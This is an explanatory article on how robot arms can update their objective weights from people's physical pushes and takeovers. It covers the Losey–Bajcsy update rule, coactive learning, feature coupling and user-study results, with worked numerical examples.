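# Correcting robot objectives from human physical corrections and interventions

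## What corrections, interventions and robot objectives are

Learning from corrections is the part of robotics that studies how a robot can change the way it does a task after a person pushes its arm while it moves or takes over its controls. It draws on the older subjects of physical human-robot interaction, which studies how a robot should respond when someone touches it, and inverse reinforcement learning, which studies how to work out what a person wants from what they do.

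*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee from the top of a cabinet down to a table while a person sits nearby. The arm carries the mug higher above the table than the person would like, so the person pushes the arm down and then lets go. What should the arm do next?

Most robots resume their plan after a person pushes them. Arms that work near people usually use impedance control, which makes the arm behave like a spring attached to its planned path, so it gives way under a hand and moves back when the hand leaves. Robohub's *Learning robot objectives from physical human interaction* (2018) traces this to the assumption that the plan is correct, which would make any push a disturbance and returning to the plan the sensible response. That is right for a stray elbow, but a person who pushed on purpose has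 to push again a moment later, and again with the next mug.

The arm's software could instead spread the push smoothly along the planned route, so that the route dips around the point of contact but still ends at the same place on the table. The arm then keeps the change after the person lets go, but the software does not infer why they pushed.

The robot could instead conclude that height matters and replan the rest of the route accordingly. Losey and colleagues compared this response with path-bending in a simulation where a point robot carried a cup across a plane and a simulated person wanted the cup kept away from a laptop. The person guided the robot back whenever it strayed too far from their intended route. After four corrections, the robot that learned from them avoided the laptop on its own. The path-bending robot needed more corrections and more effort from the person, because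 each push changed only a stretch of the route. The comparison favors learning, since the designers had already given the robot a way to measure whether it was near the laptop.

### Objectives, features and weights

An objective, or reward function, is a rule that scores robot behaviour, with higher scores for better behaviour. A feature is a measurable aspect of the robot's motion that the objective may count, such as a mug's height above the table, its tilt, the length of the route or the distance to a person. A feature's weight is how much it counts in the objective. A trajectory is the sequence of states (positions and speeds, for an arm) that the robot passes through, or plans to pass through, during the task.

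In the simplest and most common form, the score of a trajectory ξ is a weighted sum:

$$R(\xi;\theta) = \theta \cdot \Phi(\xi)$$

Here Φ(ξ) lists the features, summed along the trajectory, and θ lists their weights. For example, the arm might carry the mug along one of two routes, with made-up feature values. The high route is direct, with height 0.6 and length 0.5, while the low route is longer, with height 0.2 and length 0.7. If the weight on length is −1, which penalizes long routes, and the weight on height is 0, the high route scores −0.5 and the low one −0.7, so the arm takes the high route. Changing only the weight on height, to −1, makes the scores −1.1 and −0.9, so the arm takes the low route instead.

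Losey and colleagues start their simulated robot in roughly this condition. It considers only the length of the route, so it heads straight for the goal. The true weights θ exist only in the person's head. The robot has an estimate, θ̂, and learns from a push by moving θ̂ towards θ, using a rule derived in the next section. Losey and colleagues' full objective also subtracts a penalty for the force the person applies. Without that term, a robot that needed constant guiding could score as well as one that needed none.

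The weighted sum is an old assumption. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng treated an expert as someone maximising a linear combination of known features. They had in mind tasks like driving, where it is hard to specify how much each consideration should count against the others. The assumption keeps learning quick because the designer supplies the features and only the weights remain unknown. But if the designer didn't think to include tilt, the robot has no weight on tilt to change. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) drop the assumption and train a neural network to score the robot's states directly. The network is still an objective in the sense used here, but it has no single weight that corresponds to a feature such as height.

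An objective differs from a value function, also called a critic, which is a learned estimate of the total future reward from a state or an action. If the mug is at a good height but moving towards the laptop, an objective that scores one moment at a time gives a high score because nothing bad has happened yet, while a good value function gives a low score because its estimate reflects what is about to happen.

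### Planning against an objective, and acting from a policy

A robot with an explicit objective can act by planning. In Losey and colleagues' method, trajectory-optimisation software searches for the route from cabinet to table that scores highest under θ̂, and an impedance controller moves the arm along it. The software searches again whenever θ̂ changes, so a push near the cabinet can change how the mug arrives at the table. Other planners look only a short way ahead. *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), describes the usual method. The planner predicts the results of each candidate series of actions, adds up the rewards over a limited number of steps, and adds a value function's estimate of later rewards. It then picks the best candidate and repeats the process after the next observation. In both cases the robot chooses the option that scores highest,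 and an engineer can inspect the scores.

A robot can also act from a policy, which maps what the robot observes to what it does. For example, a policy might take in a camera image of the mug well above the table and output a command to the joints. Many current policies are neural networks, which can run without a planner or a stated objective. Such a policy may carry coffee low because the people who trained it did, but none of its parameters is the weight on height, and nothing in it records whether those people preferred to carry coffee low or did so only because of how the furniture was arranged. Even if engineers used rewards to train the network, it does not need to compute them when it runs. To make this robot carry the mug lower, someone has to change the network itself, normally by training it on more data.

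The division is less clear in real systems, which may combine a policy with a planner or build both into one network. It still matters for corrections, because it is obvious what a push should change in a planning robot (the weights in its objective) but not in a robot that uses only a policy.

### Demonstrations, corrections and interventions

People can show a robot what they want in several ways, and the resulting records differ more than the casual use of "feedback" suggests.

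In a demonstration, the person controls the robot from start to finish. Mehta and Losey describe the physical version, in which someone guides a passive arm by hand through the entire task while the robot records the trajectory. In the coffee example, the person would move the arm from the cabinet to the table. People can also demonstrate by remote control. Either way, the record covers the whole task, including the many parts the robot might have done well without help.

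A physical correction is a force a person applies to a moving robot to change what it is doing. The person and the robot share control during a correction because the robot's motors keep working. In the equations of Losey and colleagues, the person's torque is added to the robot's own. Mehta and Losey record a correction as a pair, the trajectory the robot was executing and the person's modification of it, which covers only a snippet of the task. Such a short modification is useful because it can be compared with the original trajectory. For example, a low stretch of path means little alone, but if it replaced a higher one, it shows that the person wanted the robot to move lower.

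In an intervention, a person takes over the robot's controls for part of a task. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) describes a strict version for self-driving. When the human expert judges that the car is in an unsafe situation, they take control by turning the steering wheel, steer the car back to safety, and return control by pressing a button. The expert has exclusive control throughout the recovery because people steer worse when control keeps switching between them and the machine. The method stores the expert's actions only during these recoveries. In the coffee example, a person would grab a joystick, lower the mug to a sensible height, and then give control back to the robot.

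Gao and colleagues want the log of a takeover to record what triggered it, the action the policy proposed, the action the robot executed, and the outcome. They want these details because an operator who takes the controls may be preventing a drop, repositioning a cup or finishing the job, and the robot should learn something different from each. For example, a robot should not learn from an emergency withdrawal that this is the right way to carry coffee.

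The literature uses "intervention" and "correction" loosely. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, use "intervention" for the moment when a person halts the robot and "correction" for the path the person then supplies. They record the planned trajectory, the time of the halt and the corrected trajectory. They also point out that, whichever terms are used, the person prefers the corrected path to the one it replaced but may not consider it the best. For example, someone who pushes a mug down from a height of one metre to half a metre may have wanted it at twenty centimetres and stopped when it was good enough.

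Researchers differ in how much they infer from such a record. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) reviews methods that treat a correction as a fragment of a demonstration and extrapolate the rest of the path, methods that treat it as evidence about the parameters of an objective, and methods that infer only a preference for the new path over the old one. The last approach assumes the least but also leaves the most undecided.

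### Inferring, copying and trying

Three families of learning methods turn these records into changed behaviour.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an objective from behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell posed the problem as extracting a reward function from optimal behaviour. A robot that learns from a person's push makes the same inference, but from far less data and from behaviour that is not optimal.

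Behavioural cloning trains a policy to output the action a person took, given what the robot observed at each moment of a recording. It needs no objective. Its well-known weakness is that small mistakes carry the robot into situations the recordings never covered, where it makes more mistakes. Kelly and colleagues collect takeovers partly to get data from those situations.

In reinforcement learning, a robot tries actions, an objective assigns rewards to the results, and an algorithm adjusts the robot's policy to increase the expected total reward. Someone has to supply the objective first, and on a real arm every failed attempt takes time and may break something.

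### Repairing the objective or patching the behaviour

Suppose that after the push the owner moves the arm to a different kitchen with a different table. If the push changed the weight on height, the planner will choose a low route there too, without another push. This is repairing the objective, which means changing what the robot pursues so that its behaviour also improves in situations nobody corrected. If the push changed only the route over the old table, the arm will carry the mug high in the new kitchen and the owner will have to correct it again. This is patching the behaviour, which means changing what the robot does only in the corrected situation and others much like it.

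Losey and colleagues use a room with two tables to explain why a correction should repair the robot's objective. If a person corrects the robot so that it moves closer to one table, a robot that has learned an objective will also move closer to the next. The idea goes back to Ng and Russell, who called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). A policy ties actions to particular observations, while an objective defines what counts as doing the task well, which can stay the same when the furniture changes.

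Learning an objective can produce only a patch, and training a policy can produce a repair that carries over to new settings. If the only feature that fits a person's push is "distance from this particular point in the room", the learned weight will reproduce the correction perfectly but be useless in another kitchen. Physical Intelligence reports early signs that its general-purpose robot policy, *π0.7* (2026), can recombine skills to solve new problems, such as operating unfamiliar kitchen appliances. This does not show whether a few corrections to such a policy would generalize as widely as its original training. Distinguishing a repair from a patch requires testing the robot in situations where nobody corrected it.

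With patching, the person has to make the same correction in every new kitchen. Attempting a repair risks learning a wrong weight, which does harm wherever the robot goes, and a single push can be misinterpreted in many ways. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) gives the example of a person dragging an arm away from a laptop. The same drag moves the arm away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, so a learner can fit the correction but pick the wrong explanation for it.

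The coffee example has the same problem. A person sitting in a chair who pulls the robot's arm down will probably also pull it towards themselves. If the robot attributes part of that correction to a preference for being close to people, it will from then on move hot coffee towards whoever is sitting there, which nobody wants. This is unintended learning, a change in the robot's objective that the person did not mean to teach. Losey and colleagues simulated almost exactly this mistake. The simulated person's downward corrections drifted towards their own body, and they then had to make further corrections to undo what the earlier ones had taught.

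## How a push on a robot arm becomes a change in its objective

To learn from a push, a robot needs a model of why people push. Bajcsy, Losey, O'Malley and Dragan proposed one in 2017, in the conference paper that Robohub's article summarizes, and Losey and colleagues extended it in 2021. The researchers started with an exact statement of the problem, which is too hard to solve while an arm is moving, and reduced it to a single line of arithmetic through a series of simplifications, each of which gives something up.

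### The person's weights as a hidden state

At any moment the arm is in a state x (its joint positions and speeds), its motors apply a torque u_r, and the person may add a torque u_h. The reward for that moment is

$$r = \theta \cdot \phi(x) - \lambda \lVert u_h \rVert^2$$

Here φ(x) lists the features at that moment, and λ sets the size of the penalty for the person's effort. Only the person knows the true weights θ, so Losey and colleagues treat them as a hidden part of the state, which also includes the joint positions that the sensors can read. This makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem whose state is partly hidden. The software keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible θ, and treats each push as an observation that it uses to revise the belief.

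To revise the belief, the software has to know how probable each push would be under each possible θ. The method assumes that

$$P(u_h \mid x, u_r; \theta) \propto e^{Q(x,\; u_r + u_h;\; \theta)}$$

Q is the total reward from now on if the arm moves under the combined torque and then acts optimally for the rest of the task. Because of the exponential, a push that leads to one more unit of reward is about 2.7 times as likely. People in this model mostly push in helpful directions, sometimes push clumsily, and rarely make things much worse. The form comes from earlier work on inverse reinforcement learning and from cognitive science, where it is called the Boltzmann distribution.

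Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the person can either push the mug down or leave it alone, and the software considers only two possibilities, that they want the mug low or that they don't care. If they want it low, pushing earns one more unit of reward than doing nothing, so the model puts the probability of a push at 73%. If they don't care, pushing earns half a unit less because of the effort, and the probability is 38%. A robot that starts with a 10% belief that the person wants the mug low should move to 18% after one push and 29% after two.

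A robot that ignores pushes can be described the same way. Its model assigns any particular push the same probability whatever the person wants, so the two percentages in the example would be equal and the belief would stay at 10%.

Q is calculated as if the arm will act optimally after the push, which it could do only if that one push taught it the true weights. People soon notice that the arm hasn't learned what they want, and they may then push harder or exaggerate their corrections, which the formula does not describe.

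### Three simplifications

For an arm with seven joints and an objective with two features, the state contains sixteen continuous quantities (a position and a speed for each joint, plus the two weights). The arm needs an answer in between a millisecond and a second, but Losey and colleagues point out that solvers available in 2017 could not find exact answers within a second even for a toy problem with four such quantities.

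The first simplification, known as QMDP, separates estimation from control. It comes from *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, 1995). The software plans as though θ will become visible at the next time step. One part of the program then chooses the best action under the current belief, while another updates the belief with Bayes' rule after each push. The drawback is that the robot never acts to gather information. For example, it would not lower the mug a little to see whether the person objects, because the planner assumes θ is about to become visible anyway. The robot also never relies on the person to move it, which suits the designers.

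Next, the software drops the full belief and keeps only the most probable weights, θ̂. That leaves one number per feature to store and update, but these numbers don't show whether they are a first guess or an estimate based on twenty pushes.

The last simplification replaces policies with whole trajectories. An optimal policy would specify a torque for every state the arm could possibly reach. The software instead plans one route, ξ_r, with the highest score θ̂·Φ(ξ), and leaves it to impedance control to keep the arm near that route:

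$$u_r = K_r(q_r - q) + B_r(\dot{q}_r - \dot{q})$$

In this formula, q is the joints' actual position, q_r is their planned position, and the dots mark speeds. The stiffness K_r sets how hard the motors pull the arm back towards the plan, and the damping B_r keeps the arm from oscillating. Under a steady push, the arm settles where the motors' pull balances the push. Losey and O'Malley (2017), in *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, used a stiffness of 35 newton-metres per radian on a wrist robot, so a steady push of 3.5 newton-metres would hold a joint about six degrees away from its plan.

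The resistance also helps the person. After each update, Losey and colleagues replan the route from the start of the task, although replanning from the arm's current position would save computing time. If the plan always passed through the arm's current position, the spring would have nothing to pull towards, and the person could not feel where the arm was heading or whether it needed another push.

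### From a force to an intended path

Working with trajectories creates a new difficulty. The objective scores whole routes, but a push is a force at one moment. The software therefore constructs the route that the person seems to want, called the intended trajectory:

$$\xi_h = \xi_r + \mu A^{-1} U_h$$

ξ_r is the planned route, written as a list of waypoints. U_h is a list of the same length that contains the person's torque at the moment of the push and zeros everywhere else. The matrix A⁻¹ spreads that single entry over the neighbouring waypoints, and μ sets how far a given force moves them.

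For example, suppose a route has five waypoints, the first and last are fixed, and a person pushes down on the middle one. Losey and colleagues (2021) used a version of A that measures differences between routes by their velocities. With this version, a push that lowers the middle waypoint by 20 centimetres also lowers the second and fourth by 10 centimetres each. If A measured the distance at each waypoint separately, only the middle one would drop, leaving a spike in the route. The 2017 version used accelerations instead of velocities. The idea of choosing such a measure comes from Dragan, Muelling and colleagues (2015). Their paper, *Movement Primitives via Optimization*, adapts a demonstrated movement to new endpoints and also shows that a robot can learn a suitable measure from its user.

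The choice of A is a guess about what the person meant. One person may want the mug low only while it passes a shelf, and another may want it low all the way to the table. Both may give the same push at the same moment, and the software will then construct the same intended path for both.

It also matters whether the contact was intentional. The arm might have hit a chair, or the person might have brushed against it. Losey and O'Malley recommend filtering the measured force, and in their experiment they ignored forces below a threshold. Accidental contact does more harm to a robot that learns objectives than to one that only yields, because the robot that learns may still be acting on the contact after it ends.

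### From an intended path to a new weight

The software can now apply the exponential model to routes instead of torques. A person is more likely to intend a route that scores well under their true weights, and less likely to intend one far from the robot's plan, since moving the arm further takes more effort:

$$P(\xi_h \mid \xi_r; \theta) \propto e^{\theta \cdot \Phi(\xi_h) - \lambda \lVert \xi_h - \xi_r \rVert^2}$$

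Turning this into a proper probability means dividing by the total over every route the person might have intended, and the software has no time to add that up. Losey and colleagues approximate the total with Laplace's method, which replaces the function near the planned route with a bell curve whose area has a known formula. The result is

$$P(\xi_h \mid \xi_r; \theta) \approx e^{\theta \cdot (\Phi(\xi_h) - \Phi(\xi_r)) - \lambda \lVert \xi_h - \xi_r \rVert^2}$$

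The weights θ now appear only in their product with the feature difference, ΔΦ = Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r). The effort term does not contain θ, so it does not affect which weights are most probable.

The remaining ingredient is a prior, a statement of which weights were plausible before anyone pushed. The method uses a bell curve centred on the initial weights θ̂⁰, with a variance α. If each push counts as separate evidence, the most probable weights are the ones that maximize

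$$\theta \cdot \sum \Delta\Phi \; - \; \frac{1}{2\alpha}\lVert \theta - \hat{\theta}^0 \rVert^2$$

The first term favours weights under which the intended routes beat the planned ones by as much as possible, and the second holds the weights near their starting values. Setting the derivative to zero gives θ̂ = θ̂⁰ + αΣΔΦ. The software does not need to store old pushes to compute this sum, because it can add each one as it arrives:

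$$\hat{\theta} \leftarrow \hat{\theta} + \alpha\,(\Phi(\xi_h) - \Phi(\xi_r))$$

A feature's weight goes up if the feature is higher along the intended route than along the planned one, and goes down if it is lower. The variance α now acts as a learning rate. A large α means the designer put little trust in the initial weights, so each push changes them more. Losey and colleagues call this all-at-once learning because one push changes the weight of every feature that differs between the two routes. They also tested a version that changes only one weight at a time.

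The rule has no test for whether the robot has learned enough. A push always produces an intended route that differs from the plan, so the weights keep changing for as long as someone pushes in a direction that changes a feature. Learning stops when the person is satisfied and lets go. If the weights have changed too much by then, the person has to push the other way.

### A worked example

Suppose the feature is closeness to the table, scaled from 0 to 1, and its weight starts at 0. The planned route has a closeness of 0.2. The person pushes the mug down, and the software constructs an intended route with a closeness of 0.5. With α = 1, the new weight is 0 + 1 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.3.

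The planner then looks for the best route under the new weight. Suppose it has three candidate routes and the weight on route length stays at −1. Losey and colleagues also fixed the weight on length in their simulations, so that the learned weight expressed how much extra distance the other feature was worth. The table gives each route's score before the push, after it, and after a second push that adds another 0.3.

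| Route | Closeness | Length | Score at weight 0 | Score at weight 0.3 | Score at weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.2 | 0.50 | **−0.50** | −0.44 | −0.38 |
| Lower | 0.6 | 0.55 | −0.55 | **−0.37** | −0.19 |
| Lowest | 0.9 | 0.70 | −0.70 | −0.43 | **−0.16** |

After the first push the arm switches to the lower route, and after the second it takes the lowest. Neither is the intended trajectory, which the software constructed from the push and which had a closeness of 0.5. The software uses that trajectory only as evidence about the weights, and the planner is free to find a better route. Here it finds one closer to the table than the intended trajectory.

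### Older methods with the same update

Other researchers have reached nearly the same formula from different starting points. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, studied systems such as search engines, where a user sees a ranking and reveals a somewhat better one by clicking. Their algorithm adds the features of the better ranking to the weights and subtracts the features of the one it presented. This is the robot's update with α = 1. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) derives the same rule as a gradient step within a general scheme for learning from corrections.

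Shivaswamy and Joachims also proved that the user never has to supply the best answer. It is enough that each correction closes at least some fixed fraction c of the gap between what the system offered and the best it could have offered. After T rounds the average regret, meaning the average size of that gap under the user's true objective, is then at most

$$\frac{2R\,\lVert\theta\rVert}{c\,\sqrt{T}}$$

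where R is the largest possible size of a feature list. The proof is short. The system always offers the option that scores highest under its current weights, so a correction never points in the direction of those weights, and after T corrections their overall size can have grown to at most 2R√T. Meanwhile, each correction raises the product of the learned and true weights by exactly the amount that the user's version improved on the system's. That product cannot exceed the sizes of the two sets of weights multiplied together, so the improvements add up to at most 2R√T‖θ‖. Since each one closes at least a fraction c of its gap, the gaps add up to at most that figure divided by c, and dividing by T gives the bound.

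Halving this bound takes four times as many corrections, and Shivaswamy and Joachims showed that no algorithm for this setting can improve on that rate in general. The guarantee suits physical corrections, since people often stop correcting once the motion is good enough, but it requires the corrected trajectory to be better than the robot's plan. The robot has to infer that whole trajectory from one force, whereas a search engine infers a better ranking from clicks. If the spreading step bends the trajectory over the laptop, the result may be worse than the plan. The full bound has an extra term that grows with such failures.

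*Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016) applied the algorithm to two-armed robots doing household chores and grocery checkout. In one example, a robot plans to carry a knife too close to a flower. The user holds the robot's wrist, which makes the arm easy to move, and shifts one waypoint of the plan to a better place. The robot then updates its weights and does better on the next attempt. Users previewed each plan in a simulator before deciding how to correct it, because early plans could be far from what they wanted. In the method of Losey and colleagues, the user corrects the robot during the motion, and the correction changes the rest of that motion.

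The update also resembles one in *Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006), which teaches outdoor robots to choose routes from examples. At each step, the method compares the features of the expert's route with those of the best route under the current weights, and moves the weights towards the expert's. It also requires the expert's route to score better than the alternatives by a margin, which is larger for alternatives that differ more from it. Removing the margin requirement and replacing the expert's route with the intended trajectory gives the robot arm's update. To test whether the learned weights carried over to new places, Ratliff and colleagues trained on example routes in one part of a map and then planned in a part not used for training. Examples that followed roads produced a planner that followed roads there too, and examples that stayed out of sight produced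 a stealthier one. This is evidence of a repaired objective, though it came from complete example routes rather than pushes.

### Three responses to one push

Impedance control, path-bending (trajectory deformation) and objective learning are the same program with different steps left out. In the worked example, impedance control alone returns the mug to a route with a closeness of 0.2. Path-bending makes the intended trajectory the new plan, so the closeness becomes 0.5 but the weight stays at 0. Objective learning uses the intended trajectory to raise the weight to 0.3, then plans again.

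The evidence for deformation is better than its place in this comparison suggests. Losey and O'Malley's original version bends only a stretch of the path just ahead. The bent stretch meets the old path at both ends with the same position and speed, so the person feels no jolt. Among such bends, the software picks one that follows the person's force while keeping the motion smooth, assuming the person will keep pushing the same way.

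They tested it with ten people who held the handle of a wrist robot as it traced a circle on a screen. On the circle were two obstacles that the robot had no information about. With impedance control alone, people applied an average torque of 4.64 newton-metres and pushed 58% of the time. With deformation added, the torque fell to 2.25 newton-metres and the share of time to 21%, and the movements became smoother. Accuracy may have suffered, since the average tracking error rose from 0.016 to 0.027 radians and the share of time spent touching obstacles rose from 0.7% to 1.4%. Neither increase was statistically significant, but a study of ten people could easily miss a real difference.

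A patch was the right response in that task because the obstacles were in two places and the original circle was correct everywhere else, so there was no general preference to learn. Losey and O'Malley named learning and replanning as future work, and expected deformation to remain faster and perhaps more intuitive. When the person does have a general preference, learning should work better, as it did in the simulation with the laptop. That simulation constructed the intended trajectory with the same formula in both conditions, so the difference came entirely from how the robot used that trajectory.

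Losey and colleagues ran a second simulation, in which the simulated person wanted the cup nearer the table, to measure how much the approximations reduced performance. They compared their fast method with a full QMDP solution that kept a belief over two possible weights, 0 and 1. When the simulated person chose pushes according to the exponential model, the regret on a normalized scale was 0.55 for the full solution and 0.62 for the fast method. When the simulated person guided the robot back to a preferred route, the full solution again did slightly better, because it needed a correction at one fewer time step. Impedance control did far worse than both methods.

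Losey and colleagues consider the loss negligible next to the gap with impedance control. But the test was easy, because it had only one unknown weight with two possible values, and the researchers chose the fast method's learning rate so that its first update would match the full solution's. The benchmark also included the first simplification, so the simulation cannot measure what a robot loses by never testing the person's wishes.

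### The study with people

The first user study compared objective learning with impedance control on a seven-joint Kinova JACO2 arm. The ten participants came from the Berkeley community, and all had technical backgrounds but had never used the robot. After a practice task, each person corrected the arm in three tasks, twice with each controller. Half of the participants started with objective learning and half with impedance control. The arm carried a cup from one place to another in about 15 seconds and always began with a wrong objective. In the first task it tilted the cup, in the second it carried the cup too high above the table, and in the third it passed over a laptop.

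When the arm learned, people used less force and spent less time pushing, and the cup's path came closer to the right one. Losey and colleagues measured the path's error as task cost, the gap between the relevant feature's value on the cup's path and its value on the ideal path. All three differences were statistically significant (p < 0.0001), with the clearest effect on force and the weakest on task cost. The data came from 120 trials but only ten people.

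Participants also filled in a survey on a seven-point scale, where higher ratings were better.

| Rating | Impedance control | Objective learning |
|---|---|---|
| The robot understood what the person wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| The robot needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| The robot collaborated | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Its response was easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |
| Its response was unsurprising | 3.10 | 3.70 |

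The first three differences were large and significant, while the last two, which concern predictability, could easily be chance (p = 0.82 and p = 0.37). One participant reported that after a hard push the arm "would seem to fall into another mode" and then do the task correctly. The worked example suggests a possible reason. A weight can rise for a while without changing which route scores highest, until a little more pressure gives a different route the highest score and the whole plan changes. An arm under impedance control makes the same error every time, so it is easy to anticipate. On their second attempt at a task, people did marginally better with impedance control but not with learning, which may mean that impedance control is easier to get used to.

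Some of these results follow almost directly from the design. The impedance-controlled arm started with a wrong plan and had no means of changing it, so people had to hold it on course or give up. Comparing learning with deformation would have been a harder test, but Losey and colleagues did that only in simulation. The study does show that people who had never touched the arm before could change its objective in the middle of a 15-second motion, with pushes that were surely less tidy than the simulated ones.

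The experimenters also settled the hardest parts of the problem in advance. They chose the true objective, because they had no way to know each participant's preferences, and showed people the desired path before each task. Participants may therefore have been steering the arm along a remembered path rather than expressing a preference. The experimenters had also given the arm the feature each task required, such as the cup's tilt or its distance from the laptop, so no one had to correct something the arm could not represent. Even with the right features, the method cannot learn a preference about timing, such as wanting the arm to slow down near a person, because that would need a different way of inferring the intended path.

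The study also did not test whether a correction in one setting improved behaviour in another. It showed that a push changed the rest of the same motion, and the 2017 paper lists how and when to transfer a learned objective to new tasks as an open question. Transferring a weight helps only if the push changed the right one. In this study a push could hardly change the wrong weight, because each task had two features, route length and the one that needed correcting, and only one weight was left to learn.

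## When one push changes several things at once

A person who pushes down on a robot's hand usually also tilts whatever it is holding, such as a cup. If the arm reaches straight out and the hand is 70 centimetres from the shoulder, turning the shoulder joint by 10 degrees lowers the hand by about 12 centimetres and tips the cup by 10 degrees, unless the wrist turns back by the same amount. A person who wants the cup lower but still level has to guide several joints at once while the motors pull the arm back towards its planned path.

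The software then includes the accidental change in the intended trajectory. A force at the robot's hand produces torques at several joints, and the formula for the intended trajectory changes the path of each of those joints. The resulting path carries the cup lower, as the person wanted, but also tilted. In *QuickLAP*, Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues call this problem feature coupling and give the example of someone who slows a semi-autonomous car and accidentally shifts its position in the lane.

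Suppose the objective has two features, closeness to the table and uprightness of the cup, and the person's true weights are 0.5 and 0.2. The robot starts with 0 and 0.2, so only the weight on closeness is wrong. The person pushes the cup down and accidentally tilts it, which gives a feature difference of +0.4 for closeness and −0.3 for uprightness. With a learning rate of α = 1, the all-at-once rule raises the weight on closeness to 0.4 and lowers the one on uprightness to −0.1. Because that weight is now negative, a tilted cup scores better than an upright one, and the planner will favor routes that tilt the cup. Path-bending would also have copied the tilt, but only into the current route.

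### Learning about one feature at a time

Bajcsy, Losey, O'Malley and Dragan proposed a remedy in *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time*, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI announced in *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018). They assume a person means to change only one feature at any moment. The software has to work out which one and update only that feature's weight.

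In the derivation by Losey and colleagues, the software first asks what an ideal correction would look like. If the person wants to change the weight on feature i, they should push the arm towards the route that the planner would choose if that weight changed slightly. The features of the planned route would then change in the direction

$$J_i = \frac{\partial \Phi(\xi_r)}{\partial \hat{\theta}_i}$$

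Real corrections only roughly follow this direction, so the method again uses an exponential model:

$$P(\Delta\Phi \mid i) \propto e^{|J_i \cdot \Delta\Phi|}$$

The most probable feature is the one with the largest |J_i · ΔΦ|. The absolute value is there because the weight may need to go up or down.

Calculating J_i requires finding how the best route changes with each weight, which takes too long to do during a push. Losey and colleagues therefore assume that changing a weight mainly changes its own feature. J_i then becomes a list with a one in position i and zeros elsewhere, and |J_i · ΔΦ| becomes the size of the change in feature i. The software picks the feature that changed most and applies the usual update to its weight alone. The features must share a common scale, because otherwise the choice would depend on whether the designer measured height in centimetres or metres.

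In the example, closeness changed by 0.4 and uprightness by 0.3, so the software raises the weight on closeness to 0.4 and leaves the weight on uprightness at 0.2. But if the person lowers the cup less and tilts it more, so that closeness changes by +0.2 and uprightness by −0.35, the software picks uprightness and learns only from the accidental tilt.

The rule can also fail when the person intends two changes. Suppose the robot starts with weights of 0 and −0.1, and the person lowers the cup and straightens it in one movement. The rule discards the smaller change. The table shows the distance between the robot's weights and the person's true weights in each case.

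| Change in closeness and uprightness | Before the push | After all-at-once | After one-at-a-time |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.4 and −0.3, tilt accidental | 0.50 | 0.32 | **0.10** |
| +0.2 and −0.35, tilt accidental | 0.50 | **0.46** | 0.61 |
| +0.4 and +0.3, both intended | 0.58 | **0.10** | 0.32 |

Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *StROL*, derive a condition that explains these results. If e is the true weights minus the robot's weights, and g is the feature difference that the rule uses, an update brings the robot closer to the true weights only when

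$$\alpha \lVert g \rVert^2 < 2\, e \cdot g$$

The right-hand side is positive only if the update points partly towards the true weights, and the left-hand side penalizes overshooting. When the software picks uprightness in the middle row, e·g is zero because that weight was already correct, so any update makes the estimate worse. The all-at-once rule also learns the tilt from that push, but it learns something useful about closeness too.

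Missing a change the person intended does less harm than learning an accidental one, because the software makes a new choice of what to learn at every time step of a push, and the person can also push again. But a small difference can change that choice. If the cup's uprightness falls by 0.35, the robot learns the right lesson when closeness changes by 0.36 and the wrong one when it changes by 0.34.

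Some of these failures come from the shortcut rather than the original idea. Suppose the arm can reach low routes only by turning its wrist. Raising the weight on closeness would then change the two features in the proportion 1 to −0.5, and raising the weight on uprightness would change them in the proportion −0.5 to 0.6. For the push of +0.2 and −0.35, the full formula gives closeness a value of 0.375 and uprightness 0.31. It correctly picks closeness because a request for a lower route would include a tilt on this arm. Losey and colleagues used the shortcut in their experiments.

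### Why bias does more harm than noise

Losey and colleagues compared the two rules in their simulation of a person whose downward pushes drift towards their body. The robot had to learn two weights, whose true values were 0.5 for closeness to the table and 0 for closeness to the person. When the simulated person instead corrected the robot perfectly, the robot learned these weights and produced the same motion under both rules.

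With the drift and some random variation in the pushes, the person had to correct the all-at-once robot during 5.24 time steps on average and the one-at-a-time robot during 3.56, about a third fewer. Some of the extra corrections removed a preference for being near the person that the all-at-once robot had accidentally learned early on.

Because the update adds up feature differences, random errors partly cancel over several pushes, but consistent errors accumulate. For example, if every push adds an accidental 0.1 to a weight, nine pushes add 0.9. If each push is equally likely to add or subtract 0.1, the typical error after nine pushes is only 0.3, since it grows with the square root of the number of pushes. A consistent bias also affects the pushes meant to correct it, so someone who tends to pull the arm towards their chair will push it away less effectively than they intend.

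Even random errors matter when there are only a few pushes, because they have little chance to cancel out. The simulated person had both noise and bias, so the result doesn't show how much of the extra work each caused. The one-at-a-time rule also helps against bias only while the accidental change is smaller than the intended one. If the accidental change is larger, the software will keep picking the wrong feature.

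### The comparison with people

Losey and colleagues then tested both rules on the JACO2 arm with twelve new participants, eleven of whom had technical backgrounds. The objective weighted route length, closeness to the table and the cup's orientation, and participants could teach the last two weights. In one task, only the weight on closeness was wrong, so the arm carried the cup too high. In the other, both weights were wrong, so the arm also held the cup at the wrong angle. Each participant did both tasks with both rules.

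The one-at-a-time rule made significantly fewer updates in the wrong direction, for both weights and in both tasks. When both weights started out wrong, its final weights were also better aligned with the true ones, and the route planned from them had lower regret.

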